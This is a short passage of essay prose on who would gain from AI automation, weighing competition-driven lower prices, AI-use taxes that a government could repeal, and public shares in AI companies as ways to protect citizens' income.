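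It is also uncertain who would receive the gains from automation. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, calls this a hard economic question whose answer depends on conditions in several markets. If AI companies competed fiercely, much of the gain could reach customers as lower prices instead of making a few owners rich. But lower prices would be little help to people with no income.

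*Token Taxes* proposes taxing AI use and argues that governments should pass such taxes while they still have a reason to care about citizens. The timing makes sense, but a government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal the tax. Giving people shares in AI companies might be harder to reverse, because the government would have to take property from millions of owners, though those owners would still need courts willing to protect them.
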